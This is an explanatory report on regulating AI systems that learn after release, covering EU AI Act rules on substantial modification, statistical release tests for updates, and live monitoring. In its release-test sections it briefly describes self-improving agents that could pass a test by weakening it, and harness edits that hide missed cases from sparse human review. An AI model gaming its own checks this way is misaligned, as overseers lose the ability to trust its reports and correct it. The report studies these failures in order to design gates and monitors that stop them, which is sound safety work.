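*EU AI Act Commission Draft Guidelines High Risk AI Systems*, a briefing by the law firm Arthur Cox, reports that the Commission's draft guidelines on high-risk classification extend to interconnected systems whose linked actions serve a high-risk purpose. This helps to decide whether the combination is high-risk, but not whether an update to one part requires a new assessment of the whole.

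### The incentive to describe changes broadly

Changes foreseen in the first assessment do not require a new one, so a provider has a reason to include as many as possible. CERRE calls the breadth of the first assessment a strategic choice. If a provider plans only for yearly retraining, it may need a new assessment when it adds a data source or replaces a model. It may never need one if its first assessment also covers those changes.

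A broad plan lets a vendor fix faults quickly and keeps customers from becoming providers because of a routine adjustment. It should also require more work at the start, since Recital 128 exempts learned changes only if the provider assessed them in advance. A vague promise to improve the model over time should not qualify. In most Annex III areas, however, the vendor itself decides whether its plan qualifies, and an authority may examine the documents only years later, if at all.

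CERRE proposes that the Commission's guidelines include criteria for deciding when a change is likely to affect compliance, which would make it easier to predict when a changed system must be assessed again. The criteria would cover new functions that create or increase risks, and significant effects on performance or on qualities such as bias, robustness and interpretability. Numerical thresholds could support these criteria where feasible.

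CERRE also wants a typology of changes that can alter a system's risks. It would cover changes to the model, such as fine-tuning; to the surrounding system, such as new tools or instructions; to safeguards, such as output filters; and to the organisation, such as who oversees the system. This is useful because a company could weaken a filter or remove a human reviewer without altering the model. A typology does not show how large a change is, so regulators would still need the criteria.

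The guidelines would then list examples of changes that do and do not count as substantial. CERRE points to EU guidance on medical device software, which combines such examples with a flowchart. Another model is draft guidance on the Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's law on the security of digital products. Its criteria include whether an update creates new ways to attack a product or makes a known risk more likely or more harmful.

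CERRE argues that routine updates should generally remain outside the rule, because the cost of repeated assessments could discourage improvements. Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft were among the CERRE members that supported or gave input to the series that includes the paper, and companies like these would benefit from a lenient reading. But CERRE also suggests checking periodically whether many small updates have together become a substantial modification. Without such a check, a provider could completely change a system through updates that were each too small to count as one.

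When a provider tests a new version on some users of an existing product, regulators could regard this as research or as deployment of a modified system. The Act exempts research and testing before a product goes on the market, but not testing in real-world conditions. Article 60 allows real-world tests of high-risk systems under conditions that include a testing plan, registration and informed consent. But the Act defines these tests as temporary, so they would not suit a product like Cursor's Tab, which needs a new release for every training step. A high-risk product that learned this way would need a plan covering all its releases.

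### What counts as learning for a language-model agent

The exception in Article 43(4) is simplest to apply to a model that updates its weights. Language-model agents can also change their behaviour based on the text they are given, the documents they look up and the notes they keep. Nannini and colleagues argue that the Act's definition of an AI system, which mentions "adaptiveness after deployment", covers learning from context, accumulating memory and adjusting to feedback. The exception may not cover all of these, because Article 43(4) uses different words, "continue to learn".

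The table applies the Act's wording to an imaginary high-risk recruitment agent. The Act does not name these mechanisms, so the answers in the last column are inferences.

| Mechanism | Example | How long the effect lasts | Likely treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Context | A recruiter asks the agent to favour shop experience | Until the conversation ends | Normal use, if the first assessment covered such requests |
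| Retrieval | A manager edits the hiring policy that the agent looks up | Until someone edits the policy again | Routine for a planned source, but a new source could be a substantial modification |
| Persistent memory | The agent notes that a manager rejects people with career gaps | Until someone deletes the note | Probably learning, and exempt only within planned limits |
| Weight updates | The agent trains automatically on past hiring decisions | Until someone restores or replaces the weights | Learning, and exempt only within planned limits |

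Persistent memory is the hardest of these to classify because it can change the agent's behavior without changing its weights, so an engineer might still call the model locked. The note about career gaps could make the agent rank later applicants differently, and the manager's next decisions could then reinforce the note. Article 15(4) addresses this kind of feedback loop. Recital 128 refers to automatic adaptation without mentioning weights, which is a good reason to treat memory as learning. If only weight updates counted, a provider could avoid reassessment by storing what the agent learned in a text file.

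Nannini and colleagues conclude that high-risk agents cannot currently meet the Act's requirements if their behaviour changes in ways nobody can trace. This seems right, especially for the exception, because a provider that cannot trace a change cannot show that the change stayed within the plan. The conclusion does not rule out every agent with a memory, because a provider could restrict what the agent stores, keep a record of it and test its effect.

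General-purpose agents present a different problem, because they often have no assessed version to compare changes against. CERRE gives the example of a company that licenses an assistant for all its staff, some of whom use it to summarise CVs or compare candidates. It is unclear whether this makes the company the provider of a high-risk recruitment system. An agent might also start such work by itself while pursuing a broader task.

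The Commission's draft guidelines on classification would place more responsibility on the provider. According to datalawgy's *Commission´s Draft Guidelines on the Classification of High-Risk AI Systems*, a system's intended purpose would include high-risk uses if its provider presented it as broadly applicable without consistently excluding them. Excluding them in the terms of service would not be enough if the provider's marketing promoted them.

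### The compute threshold for modified general-purpose models

The Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, the large models on which companies build many different products. A company that significantly changes the generality, capabilities or systemic risk of somebody else's model may become the provider of the modified model. The Commission's July 2025 guidelines set the indicative threshold at a modification that takes more than one third of the computing power used to train the original. *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025) describes the guidelines as non-binding but a valuable sign of how regulators are likely to apply the Act.

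For a model trained with 10²⁵ operations, the level above which the Act presumes systemic risk, a modification would have to use more than about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations to cross the threshold. Ordinary fine-tuning uses a tiny fraction of that. The threshold is practical because a company can estimate its computing needs before it starts, and small firms that adapt a model do not take on a large developer's duties.

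The main criticism of a compute threshold is that it measures the effort behind a change, not its effect. Wilf-Townsend's objection to compute thresholds for models that learn in use applies here too. A system can gain abilities without ordinary training, as Fan and colleagues' self-editing model and Google DeepMind's Big Sleep showed. A threshold based on capability tests would measure such gains more directly, but the tests would cost more and could be run only after the change was made. Computing power is a reasonable first filter, but a modification below the threshold can still be important.

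CERRE notes that a company using its own modified model only for internal processes should generally not have a model provider's duties. This exemption does not apply if the process is essential to a product or service for others, if it affects people's rights, or if the model poses systemic risk. CERRE warns that companies may struggle to tell when an internal process has become essential to a service.

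### Dates and missing guidelines

The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the main high-risk requirements, which were due to apply from August 2026. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems on the Annex III list, such as recruitment software, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products under EU safety law, such as medical devices. The regulation attributes the delay to late technical standards and the slow appointment of national authorities.

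A high-risk system on the market before the relevant date can remain on sale without meeting the new requirements, as long as its design does not change significantly. New copies of the same type and model are also exempt. A vendor therefore has a reason to release a system before that date and then avoid redesigning it, even if a redesign would make it safer. The regulation does not specify whether learned changes to a model's weights can count as a significant change in design. If they do not, an adaptive system could keep changing for years without ever being assessed under the Act.

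The rules for medical devices could also become narrower. By August 2027, the Commission must specify where existing product laws already give equivalent protection, so that it can limit the AI Act's requirements for those products. The provisions it may limit include Article 15, which contains the duty on feedback loops, and Article 25, which covers companies that modify a system.

Article 96 requires the Commission to issue guidelines on substantial modification but sets no deadline. In January 2026, Interoperable Europe's *Guidelines for implementing the AI Act* (2026) announced that the Commission would develop guidance on many practical issues during the year. In June, CERRE still described the guidelines on substantial modification as forthcoming, and the Commission does not appear to have published them by early December. Until it does, a vendor planning a learning system for 2027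 has to decide for itself which changes its first assessment should cover.

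## Testing each update before it goes live

A release test is a rule for accepting or rejecting a candidate version of a system based on evidence about it. Every plan for future changes depends on such a rule, and in the US and the EU the maker designs it. The rule can accept an update that makes the system worse or reject one that would have made it better, and reducing one of these errors usually increases the other. Over many updates, small losses and occasional wrong approvals accumulate, and a rule designed for a single update does not prevent this.

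Soon after the FDA published its discussion paper on change plans, Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019) noted that the agency had not specified how a maker should decide which updates to release. Their paper, *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, treated that decision as a statistical problem.

### Which updates are acceptable

Feng and colleagues score each version on several measures, such as sensitivity and specificity, and give each measure a margin. Let *m*ₖ(*f*) be the true score of version *f* on measure *k*, and *ε*ₖ the margin for that measure. An update from *f* to *f*′ is acceptable if

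*m*ₖ(*f*′) ≥ *m*ₖ(*f*) − *ε*ₖ for every measure, and *m*ₖ(*f*′) > *m*ₖ(*f*) for at least one.

The new version must be non-inferior to the old one on every measure, meaning no worse by more than a set margin, and better on at least one. With a margin of 5 percentage points, an update could raise sensitivity from 80% to 83% and lower specificity from 80% to 76%, but it could not lower specificity to 74%. A margin of zero would block any update that gave up a little specificity for a lot of sensitivity.

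Nobody knows the true scores, so the tester estimates them from new cases, starting from the assumption that the update is unacceptable. The definition also doesn't specify which earlier version should serve as *f*. Feng and colleagues simulated six policies, using two measures with a 5-point margin on each. Two of the policies compare each update with all earlier approved versions and limit errors over a series of updates. One caps the number of bad approvals, and the other caps the ratio of bad approvals to proven improvements.

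| Policy | Slow decline: final sensitivity | Gains, then swings: final sensitivity | Large gains: average sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept every update | Near chance | 71.1% | 79.0% |
| Compare with the last approved version | 71.5% | 80.1% | 77.1% |
| Compare with the first version | 77.9% | 74.9% | 77.9% |
| Compare with all approved versions, cap on number | 77.8% | 79.9% | 75.3% |
| Compare with all approved versions, cap on ratio | 77.7% | 79.9% | 75.7% |
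| Keep the first version | 78.8% | 69.7% | 68.2% |

### How bio-creep works

In the slow-decline simulation, each candidate is 2.5 points worse than the current version on one measure and 1.25 points better on the other, and the measure that gets worse alternates with each update. If sensitivity and specificity both start at 80%, the first update moves them to 77.5% and 81.25%, and the second moves both to 78.75%.

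Each update passes when tested against the version before it, because it lowers one measure by 2.5 points, which is within the margin, and improves the other. But each pair of updates lowers both measures by 1.25 points. After 20 updates, both have fallen 12.5 points, from 80% to 67.5%.

This arithmetic assumes that the test recognises every acceptable update. In the simulation, the maker had to prove the small gains statistically, and the policy of comparing each update with the last version let through only about nine updates in 200 rounds. Sensitivity and specificity still ended near 72%, compared with 79% for the unchanged original. Makers can cause this without bad intentions, and Feng and colleagues mention some who use fewer inputs to make their software simpler or cheaper and others who repeatedly overfit to their training data.

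### Comparing with all earlier versions

Comparing each update with the original version stops this decline at the second update. That update leaves both measures 1.25 points below the original, so it is no longer better on either and fails.

However, an update can beat the first version and still be worse than the one it replaces. In the second simulation, the candidates improved for 15 rounds and then alternated between ten rounds of decline and ten of improvement. The policy of comparing with the first version approved about 42 updates and lost much of the early progress, because the declining candidates were still better than the weak first version.

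The two strictest policies therefore compare each proposed update with every version approved so far, starting with the oldest and stopping at the first failure. An unacceptable update can pass only if it wrongly passes the comparison with the oldest version against which it is unacceptable. The tester can therefore run each comparison at the full error level instead of dividing that level among the comparisons.

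### The error budget and what it costs

Repeated testing also makes it more likely that an unacceptable update will pass. If a test has a 5% chance of passing an unacceptable update and a maker submits 20 such updates, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%.

An error budget limits the combined error rate of all the tests. *Statistical Gödel Machines* (Wu, Yin and colleagues, 2025) applies the idea to software that improves itself, and cites Feng and colleagues' work as a "primary antecedent". In one of its schedules, the *k*th test may use *δ*/[*k*(*k* + 1)] of a total budget *δ*. These shares never add up to more than *δ*, however many tests the maker runs. With a budget of 5%, the first test may have an error rate of 2.5%, the second 0.83% and the tenth 0.045%. Later updates therefore need much stronger evidence, which makes small improvements very hard to approve.

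Feng and colleagues avoid running out of error budget by limiting errors within a moving window. In their simulations, the expected number of bad approvals in a window of 15 rounds could not exceed 0.2. Once a test left the window, its share of the budget became available again. The policy that caps the ratio also adds to the budget when an update proves strictly better than the previous benchmark version. The increase depends on proven improvements rather than approvals because a maker could inflate the number of approvals by alternating between two similar versions.

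The main drawback is delay. In the simulation with large gains, every policy that allowed updates ended at about 80% sensitivity. But average sensitivity over the whole period was 75.3% under the policy that capped the number of bad approvals, against 79.0% for accepting everything, so patients would have spent longer with inferior versions. This simulation favored accepting everything, since every candidate in it was a real improvement. Feng and colleagues acknowledged that their two error-limiting policies could not control errors indefinitely without large sacrifices of this kind. They suggested that human experts do a full review every couple of years, with an automatic rule approving updates in between.

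### When the population changes

All these tests use past cases to predict how versions will perform on future ones. The error budget still works roughly as intended when patients change, as long as the versions keep the same ranking. If the ranking changes, an update that looked better during the test can become worse afterwards.

Feng and colleagues simulated old and new versions whose performance rose and fell at opposite times. The policy that capped the number of bad approvals averaged 68.7% sensitivity, compared with 71.2% for keeping the original version. At the end of the simulation, the figures were 63.3% and 77.3%. They recommend checking that the versions' performance ranking is reasonably stable before relying on their policies.

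Feng (2020), in *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings*, addressed this weakness with a method that learns how quickly to approve updates. It runs several cautious and fast approval strategies together and gives more weight to those that have recently done well. It can also abstain from making a prediction, for a fixed penalty set in advance, which a hospital might treat as leaving the case to a doctor. In Feng's simulations, the broader version of the method matched or beat the best of four fixed strategies in every setting, and no fixed strategy was the best of the four in all of them.

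Because the system can abstain, its average loss (its penalty for errors) has a guaranteed absolute limit, which is the penalty for abstaining plus a margin. Older methods guaranteed only that a system would do nearly as well as the best available series of updates, even if all the available updates were poor. Feng's limit was loose in the simulations, where the margin was 60% of the penalty for abstaining.

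Feng also tested the method on about ten years of intensive care records. Accepting every quarterly retrained model gave the lowest average loss, about 0.075, compared with about 0.08 for Feng's method. A locked model's loss rose from 0.08 to 0.10. On a dataset of Yelp reviews, a locked model's average error in predicting ratings grew from 0.85 to 1.15 stars. A strict release test can therefore do harm by keeping an ageing model in use.

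The guarantee assumes the population changes by no more than a known amount from one period to the next. It also requires correct labels for a fresh sample of cases in every period. For a product like Fibresolve, whose labels take months to arrive, such a test could not adapt quickly to a change. Monitoring after release has to cover changes that a release test cannot predict.

### Agents that edit their own harness

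When software proposes its own changes, a release test can check each one before it reaches the live system. Akhtyamov (2026), in *The Harness as the Only Mutable Surface*, simulated a compliance check at a lender. The system examines alerts about a company's owners, such as adverse news stories, and either flags or clears each case. A regulator then reinterprets the rule, and the old check starts to flag too many cases. The model's weights stay fixed and the system may repair itself only by editing its harness, so people can read, review and reverse every change.

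To pass the gate, a candidate update must produce a statistically significant reduction in the kind of error that prompted it and turn no more than 0.5% of previously correct answers into wrong ones. Over 90 runs, 144 of 7,449 candidates passed, and none of them increased errors on held-out cases.

Akhtyamov also replaced the gate with a simpler rule that accepted any edit that reduced the errors visible in recent cases. The rule accepted 550 edits, 309 of them harmful. In 49 of the 90 runs, the system ended up missing more than 10% of the cases it should have flagged.

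The simpler rule failed because analysts checked every flagged case but only 5% of cleared ones, so they rarely saw the cases the system missed. Suppose an edit removes 100 false flags but also clears 100 cases that needed a flag. The analysts would see 100 fewer errors and only about five new ones, so a dangerous edit would look like an improvement. In one setting, the rule brought false flags down to 2%, the same level as the correct repair, but the system missed 80% of the cases it should have flagged.

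For example, the gate rejected an edit instructing the system to stop treating an official designation as grounds for a flag. The edit removed 287 false flags, easily meeting the first condition, but it failed the second because it turned 864 of 6,696 correct answers wrong.

The gate also needs correct answers that match the current rule, because a correct repair looks like a mistake under the old interpretation. When Akhtyamov left the old labels in place, the gate rejected all 8,490 candidates, including 470 that were exactly the right repair. The solution was to write the new interpretation as a short program and use it to relabel the stored cases. People therefore still decide what counts as correct, and a mistake in their program would distort every later test.

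Even with the right labels, the gate blocked the correct repair 25 times, 24 of them in the setting with the largest structural change, where the repair altered many answers at once. The simulation included random errors in 2% of cases, and enough of these fell on altered answers to exceed the 0.5% limit. The system recovered in only five of the ten runs in that setting. Doubling the limit to 1% allowed all ten to recover without admitting a harmful change, but the simulation was not designed to find how high the limit could safely go.

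All the data were synthetic, and Akhtyamov used no language model. A fixed program acted as the agent, and a random search chose candidates from a preset range that included the correct repair. The held-out cases came from the same stream as the gate's test cases and got their labels from the same rule, so Akhtyamov calls the check for harmful changes "weak by construction". The simpler rule's failure is more informative, but its size depends on the assumed 5% review rate.

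Gao, Qi and Cui (2026), in *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement with Statistical Guarantees*, tested gates on two language models, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Qwen-3.8-Flash. The models worked on question answering and programming tasks while their harnesses changed over 30 rounds. When a gate accepted any update that scored higher on the validation cases, an average of 45.59% of accepted updates were not real improvements. Gao and colleagues' gate reduced this to 2.78%. They also tested two stricter gates, which limited the chance of even one bad acceptance in the whole series. One accepted no updates, and the other accepted three across all its runs.

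Their gate achieves more by limiting the expected share of bad updates among those it accepts. But it compares each candidate only with the last accepted version and allows a loss of up to 10 points, so its guarantee does not rule out bio-creep. In these short experiments, however, the agents lost almost none of their gains.

*PACE* (2026) argues against an error budget and for testing each decision separately, because a correction across rounds was so cautious that it sometimes missed the real improvement. Gao and colleagues' results give this some support. The PACE gate accepted no non-improving updates in five of their six settings, though its final scores were lower than those of their own gate. But 30 rounds is a short series, and Cursor could reach 30 releases in about a week at Composer's fastest pace. When a product changes this often, a regulator can't tell from a limit on each separate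 decision how likely a bad release is over a year.

### What a regulator should ask of a release test

A regulator should ask which earlier versions the maker compares each update with. The FDA recommends comparing it with the original and the previous version. This protects against a long decline below the original, but a product that had improved greatly could still slide back towards its starting point in small steps. Comparing each update with every approved version would prevent this. If that is impractical, the maker could use the original and the best version so far.

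The candidate must also stay fixed during and after the test. In *Lifetime-valid decisions by continually evolving AI analysts*, Sun, Zeng and Wang (2026) define a version as everything that can change a decision, including the model, prompts, tools and thresholds. They freeze the system's memory while a version is in use, so anything it learns goes into the next candidate. Changing the model alone can have a large effect on results. They cite an agent for testing hypotheses whose false-positive rate rose from 8.2% to 78.0% on one benchmark when Claude Haiku 3.5 replaced Claude Sonnet 3.5.

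An absolute floor, like those in IMVARIA's plan for Fibresolve, is necessary because a new version can be better than a bad one and still not be good enough. The floor should apply to the errors that matter most, since an update can improve one measure while making another worse. Sun and colleagues simulated an AI analyst that decides whether a drug product delivers its active substance in the same way as a reference product. The analyst was supposed to make a false claim of equivalence at most 5% of the time. When they approved updates for detecting more truly equivalent products, all 20 runs released versions that broke this limit, and the rate of false claims reached 9.8%. Their own test, which capped false claims directly, kept the rate at or below 4.5% and retained 82% of the detection power available from the best valid updates.

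Some failures do not appear in the usual accuracy figures. *Beyond P-Values* (Chakraborty, 2026) describes a toy simulation in which a model kept ranking patients by risk equally well while the average error in its stated probabilities rose from 2 to 12 percentage points.

Fresh data matter because developers can learn from a test even if they never see its cases. *Sequential algorithmic modification with test data reuse* (Feng, Pennello and colleagues, 2022), which has several FDA co-authors, simulated a developer who submitted 50 updates to a test that used the same 100 cases each time. The first model was already the best possible, so every update made it worse. The developer learned only whether each update passed and used that to choose the next one. When nothing limited the overall chance of a wrong approval across the updates, the test approved at least one worse model in 75% of runs.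 The test results indicated that the model's ability to separate the two outcomes had improved by at least 0.02, on a scale where 1 is perfect, but it had fallen by 0.025 on average.

If a maker must reuse test cases, the safest approach is to reveal only pass or fail and to set an error budget that covers every possible sequence of answers. For 15 tests, there are 32,767 possible combinations of a test and the answers before it. Dividing the budget equally among them is very strict. In another of the 2022 simulations, this approach approved an average of two updates, while a method that took account of a detailed update procedure written in advance approved 5.5. This is a practical reason to write precise change plans, since a maker that commits to its methods early can justify more releases from the same data.

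Makers can also mislead themselves by testing several candidates and submitting the one with the highest score, because scores depend partly on luck. *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (Sun, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that accounts for this, as well as for repeated testing and reused data. In experiments with up to eight candidates a round for 200 rounds, the method reduced the share of false improvements among accepted updates from as much as 20.7% to zero, though later updates needed larger gains to pass.

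New test data may cost less than makers expect. Sun and colleagues' test for drug studies freezes each version and then generates new simulated cases, although its guarantee covers only the situations it simulates. For clinical trials, *Data reuse enables cost-efficient randomized trials of medical AI models* (2025) proposes reusing results from earlier participants for whom the old and new models make the same prediction. In real datasets, successive models agreed on up to 64.8% of the patients they placed in the top 5% for risk.

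The test should cover each important subgroup, because average performance can improve while performance for one group gets much worse. Suppose a group makes up 10% of the people with a disease. If an update raises sensitivity by 2 percentage points for everyone else and lowers it by 10 points for this group, overall sensitivity still rises by 0.8 points. Akhtyamov's data contained no protected characteristics, so the simulation could not detect a change like this.

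Each subgroup needs enough patients for its own test. Suppose two versions are equally sensitive but disagree on 10% of the people with the disease. To have an 80% chance of showing that the new version's sensitivity is less than 5 percentage points worse, at the usual 5% error level, a maker would need about 250 people with the disease in every subgroup. Finding that many could take years for rare groups, and a regulator might have to accept a wider margin or pool data from several hospitals. If an update must pass in every subgroup, the maker does not have to divide the 5% error level among them, because one correct rejection is enough to block a bad update. But requiring a pass in every subgroup also makes a good update more likely to fail by chance.

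Finally, a regulator should know the size of the error budget, the period it covers and who keeps count. Wu and colleagues count failed and interrupted tests as well as successful ones, and do not let a restart reset the count. Otherwise, a maker could repeat a test until an update passed by luck. Akhtyamov's gate records every decision in a tamper-evident log before an edit goes live, which would let an inspector check the count. Wu and colleagues also keep the test, its data and the budget where the system's own updates cannot change them, because a system that edits its own code could otherwise pass by weakening the test.

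## Monitoring the live system and acting on an alarm

Monitoring means scoring the live system on current cases and raising an alarm when the results fall below an agreed limit. It covers the faults and drift that a release test cannot predict. This is still rare in medicine. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (Dolin, Li and colleagues, 2025) cites a review that found a surveillance plan for only 9% of the AI healthcare tools registered with the FDA. The paper describes current monitoring as mostly manual and sporadic, so patients may be seriously harmed before clinicians notice a decline in performance.

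### Monitoring as a repeated test

Many changes in the data do no harm, and an alarm for every change would exhaust the people who have to respond. In *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021) therefore proposed testing for a rise in errors instead of any change in the inputs. In one experiment, they distorted images of handwritten digits and gave them to a network trained on clean ones. Moving the digits out of position was arguably the mildest distortion to a human eye, but it hurt the network's accuracy most, which suggests that people are poor at guessing which changes matter.

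The test starts from the nominal risk, *R*₀, which is the system's average loss under the conditions in which its maker assessed it. If a wrong answer counts as 1 and a right one as 0, this is simply the error rate. The tolerance, *ε*, is the increase that the overseer will accept. The running risk is the average expected loss over all *t* cases since release:

*R̄*ₜ = (*R*₁ + *R*₂ + … + *R*ₜ) / *t*

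Ideally, the alarm would sound when *R̄*ₜ > *R*₀ + *ε*. Nobody knows either risk exactly, so the monitor uses an upper confidence bound *U*₀ for the nominal risk and a lower confidence bound *L*ₜ for the running risk. It raises the alarm when

*L*ₜ > *U*₀ + *ε*.

Both bounds make an alarm less likely. In Podkopaev and Ramdas's simulations, with 1,000 assessment cases, *U*₀ was about 2.5 percentage points above the measured error rate. With a tolerance of 5 points, the lower bound had to exceed the measured rate by about 7.5 points before the alarm sounded. A maker that assesses its product on few cases therefore gets a less sensitive monitor, which gives makers a bad incentive to assess less. A regulator could avoid this by setting an absolute limit, such as 80% accuracy, which the method also allows.

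### Why constant checking needs a different bound

An ordinary confidence interval is valid for one check, at a sample size fixed in advance. A monitor checks again after every batch, and every check is another chance of a false alarm. Podkopaev and Ramdas simulated a steady stream of data with a lower bound designed to be wrong at most 10% of the time. The bound met this target when they checked it once, but when they recalculated it as data arrived, the share of runs with at least one error quickly passed 10%. If the checks never stop, an ordinary test will eventually raise a false alarm.

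With an "anytime-valid" bound, the probability is at least 1 − *δ* that *L*ₜ never exceeds the true running risk, however often the overseer checks and whenever the overseer decides to stop. The chance of ever raising a false alarm is then at most *δ* plus the error allowed for *U*₀. The guarantee requires independent cases and a loss with a fixed maximum, but the mix of cases may keep changing.

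Dividing an error budget among the checks, as some release tests do, would also be valid. However, Podkopaev and Ramdas found that this gives looser bounds, and so detects less, because it does not account for the data that successive checks share.

The guarantee limits only false alarms. A monitor that never raised an alarm would satisfy it, so a regulator also needs to know how quickly the monitor detects a real decline.

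### How long an alarm can take

The running average is slow to react because it includes every earlier success. Suppose a system has handled 10,000 cases with a 10% error rate, and the rate then jumps to 20%. The tolerance is 2 points, so the limit is 12%. After *n* more cases, the expected running average is

(1,000 + 0.2*n*) / (10,000 + *n*),

which reaches 12% only when *n* = 2,500. By then the system has made about 500 further errors, 250 more than it would have made at the old rate. A hospital that confirms 20 diagnoses a day would need 125 days to collect that many cases, plus the time it takes for each diagnosis to be final.

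This calculation leaves out the statistical margins. If *U*₀ and *L*ₜ together add another 2 points, the average has to reach 14%, which takes about 6,700 cases. A longer record of good performance also lengthens the delay. With 100,000 earlier cases instead of 10,000, reaching even the 12% limit would take 25,000 new cases.

A shorter window drops old cases sooner. The table compares the running average with two rules that use only the last 500 cases. The false-alarm figures assume the error rate has stayed at 10% and count only windows that don't overlap.

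| Rule | Expected cases to reach the limit after the jump | False alarms with no change |
|---|---|---|
| All cases, limit 12% | 2,500 | Negligible after 10,000 cases |
| Last 500 cases, limit 12% | 100 | About 6% of windows |
| Last 500 cases, limit 15% | 250 | About 0.02% of windows |

A 6% rate means about a 70% chance of at least one false alarm in every 10,000 cases, and more if the monitor recalculates after each case. The 15% limit almost eliminates false alarms and still detects the jump ten times sooner than the running average. However, it is poor at detecting small increases in the error rate. If the rate rose to 12.5%, which is already beyond the tolerance, only about 4% of windows would exceed 15%. A sensible monitor would therefore use both a short window with a generous limit and a long window with a strict limit.

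Podkopaev and Ramdas describe a more formal solution, which starts a new test at every case and raises an alarm as soon as any test does. The monitor will then eventually raise a false alarm, but the method guarantees that the average wait for one is at least 1/*δ* cases, or 10,000 cases if *δ* is 0.01%. *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* (2023) develops a related method whose expected delay in detection shrinks as the increase in loss grows. A regulator might well prefer this kind of guarantee for a product that will stay in use for years, since a few false alarms do less harm than a long delay.

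An overall average can hide a decline in one subgroup, as it can in release tests, so Dolin and colleagues propose a separate test of whether errors have become concentrated in particular groups. Each group has fewer cases than the whole population, so an alarm for one group will usually come later.

### Monitoring with few or no correct answers

All these calculations count cases with a ground-truth label. When labels are late or expensive, a monitor can use another signal that errors are increasing.

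*Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels* (Nguyen, Shui and colleagues, 2025) describes D3M, a method that uses disagreement among a model's plausible predictions to detect failures. It requires a model whose last layer produces a range of plausible predictions for each case. Before release, D3M takes many batches of normal cases. For each batch, it samples several alternative sets of predictions and records the highest rate at which any set disagrees with the model's main predictions. After release, it calculates the same figure for each new batch and raises an alarm if the figure falls in the top 10% of the recorded values. The method is based on the idea that plausible predictions diverge more on the kinds of cases the model handles badly.

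With batches of 50 cases, D3M detected known declines 69% of the time on heart disease records, 74% on everyday photographs and 99% on images of lymph node tissue. The heart disease figure varied greatly between runs, with a standard deviation of 33 percentage points. Nguyen and colleagues also tested D3M on a model that uses hospital records to predict whether a patient will die within 14 days. The model's performance barely fell in the years after its training data ended, and D3M raised few alarms. When they trained a model on adults aged 18 to 52 and added patients of other ages to the test data, performance dropped and D3M detected the drop.

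D3M's false-alarm rate applies to each batch, not to the product's lifetime. At the 10% setting, a hospital that tested one batch a day would expect about three false alarms a month. Nguyen and colleagues' guarantees also depend on assumptions about how the data change.

Detecting pure concept drift, where the correct answers change but the inputs do not, requires knowing the correct answers, so any method that uses only inputs and predictions will miss it.

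When only a few cases have true labels, a second model can help estimate the system's error rate. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) uses a second model to label the remaining cases, then uses the true labels to correct that model's bias. Suppose the second model's labels imply that the system is wrong on 12% of 1,500 cases without true labels. On 100 cases with true labels, the second model's labels imply an error rate of 11%, but the real figure is 15%. The method adds the 4-point difference to the 12% and estimates the error rate at 16%.

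The estimate is unbiased even if the second model is bad, but a bad model makes it less precise. The method needs true labels for some cases at every step, and those cases must be a random sample of the current ones. In Akhtyamov's simulation, the lender's analysts rarely checked cleared cases, so the lender would first have to correct for that imbalance.

Zhang and colleagues tested the method on a language model that answered questions, with one true label and 15 unlabelled cases at each step. They introduced harder questions at step 200. The true running risk passed the limit at step 280, and the method raised an alarm at about step 500, compared with step 530 for a monitor that used only the true labels. On images with slowly worsening noise, the risk passed the limit at step 600. The method raised an alarm at about step 760, and the monitor that used only true labels did so at about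 step 800. A monitor with no labels raised no alarm during the experiment. The method shortened the delays, but most of each delay remained. The experiments generally allowed a 25% chance of a false alarm, and a stricter setting would have delayed the alarms further.

### Models that adapt while someone monitors them

In test-time adaptation, a model adjusts its weights to unlabelled data as it arrives. This can keep the model accurate when conditions change, but it can also make the model collapse and give every input the same answer. *Monitoring Risks in Test-Time Adaptation* (Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues, 2025) describes a monitor for such models that needs no labels after release.

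The monitor treats a case as a likely error when the model's uncertainty, meaning 1 minus the probability it gives its preferred answer, is above a threshold. It resets the threshold as the model changes, by running the adapted model on 1,000 labelled cases from before release. A fixed threshold would not work because some adaptation methods train the model to be more certain, so its confidence rises whether or not its answers improve.

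The result is a valid lower bound on the true risk only under one main assumption. The uncertainty signal must not mark good answers as errors more often on new data than it did on the original data, after allowing for the errors it misses. Schirmer and colleagues found that this held in nearly all their tests, but checking it requires labels for the new data, which the monitor is meant to work without.

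In tests on heavily distorted images, the monitor raised an alarm within 25 steps for every adaptation method in the main comparison. It raised no alarm on undistorted images, or on satellite photographs where errors increased but remained within the tolerance. When the researchers deliberately made a model collapse by setting its learning rate too high, the monitor detected the collapse shortly afterwards. This is encouraging because the monitor relied on the failing model's outputs.

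The monitor failed for methods that adapt only the model's last layer. Those methods made the uncertainty scores too similar to separate good answers from bad ones, so the alarm did not go off even under severe distortion. A different signal, based on how far each image lay from the model's typical example of a class, worked better. An overseer would therefore have to choose a signal that suits how the system learns. Schirmer and colleagues acknowledge that the monitor's detection delays may be too long where late detection does much more harm than a false alarm.

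For an adapting system, the running risk averages the errors of every version so far, so a bad new version can be masked by a long series of good ones, as the sudden jump was in the earlier example. A maker could reduce this problem by starting a new short window after each update while still comparing the results with the baseline version. This is practical for monthly updates, but if a product adapts to each user, the maker may never collect enough cases from any one copy, and collecting them reduces users' privacy.

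### When acting on a prediction hides whether it was right

Even complete records can mislead a monitor if people act on the system's predictions. Suppose an intensive care system warns that 100 patients will deteriorate, and 80 of them would do so without treatment. Nurses act on the warnings and prevent 50 of the 80 from deteriorating. The records show that only 30 patients deteriorated, so the warnings appear to have been right 30% of the time instead of 80%, and they would appear even less accurate if the nurses had prevented more cases. If the maker retrains the system on these records, it will learn that such patients are in little danger and may stop warning about them.

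The bias can also make the system look more accurate than it is. If doctors withdraw treatment because software predicts that a patient will die, the patient's death counts as a correct prediction. In other cases there is no outcome to check, as when nobody hires a job applicant.

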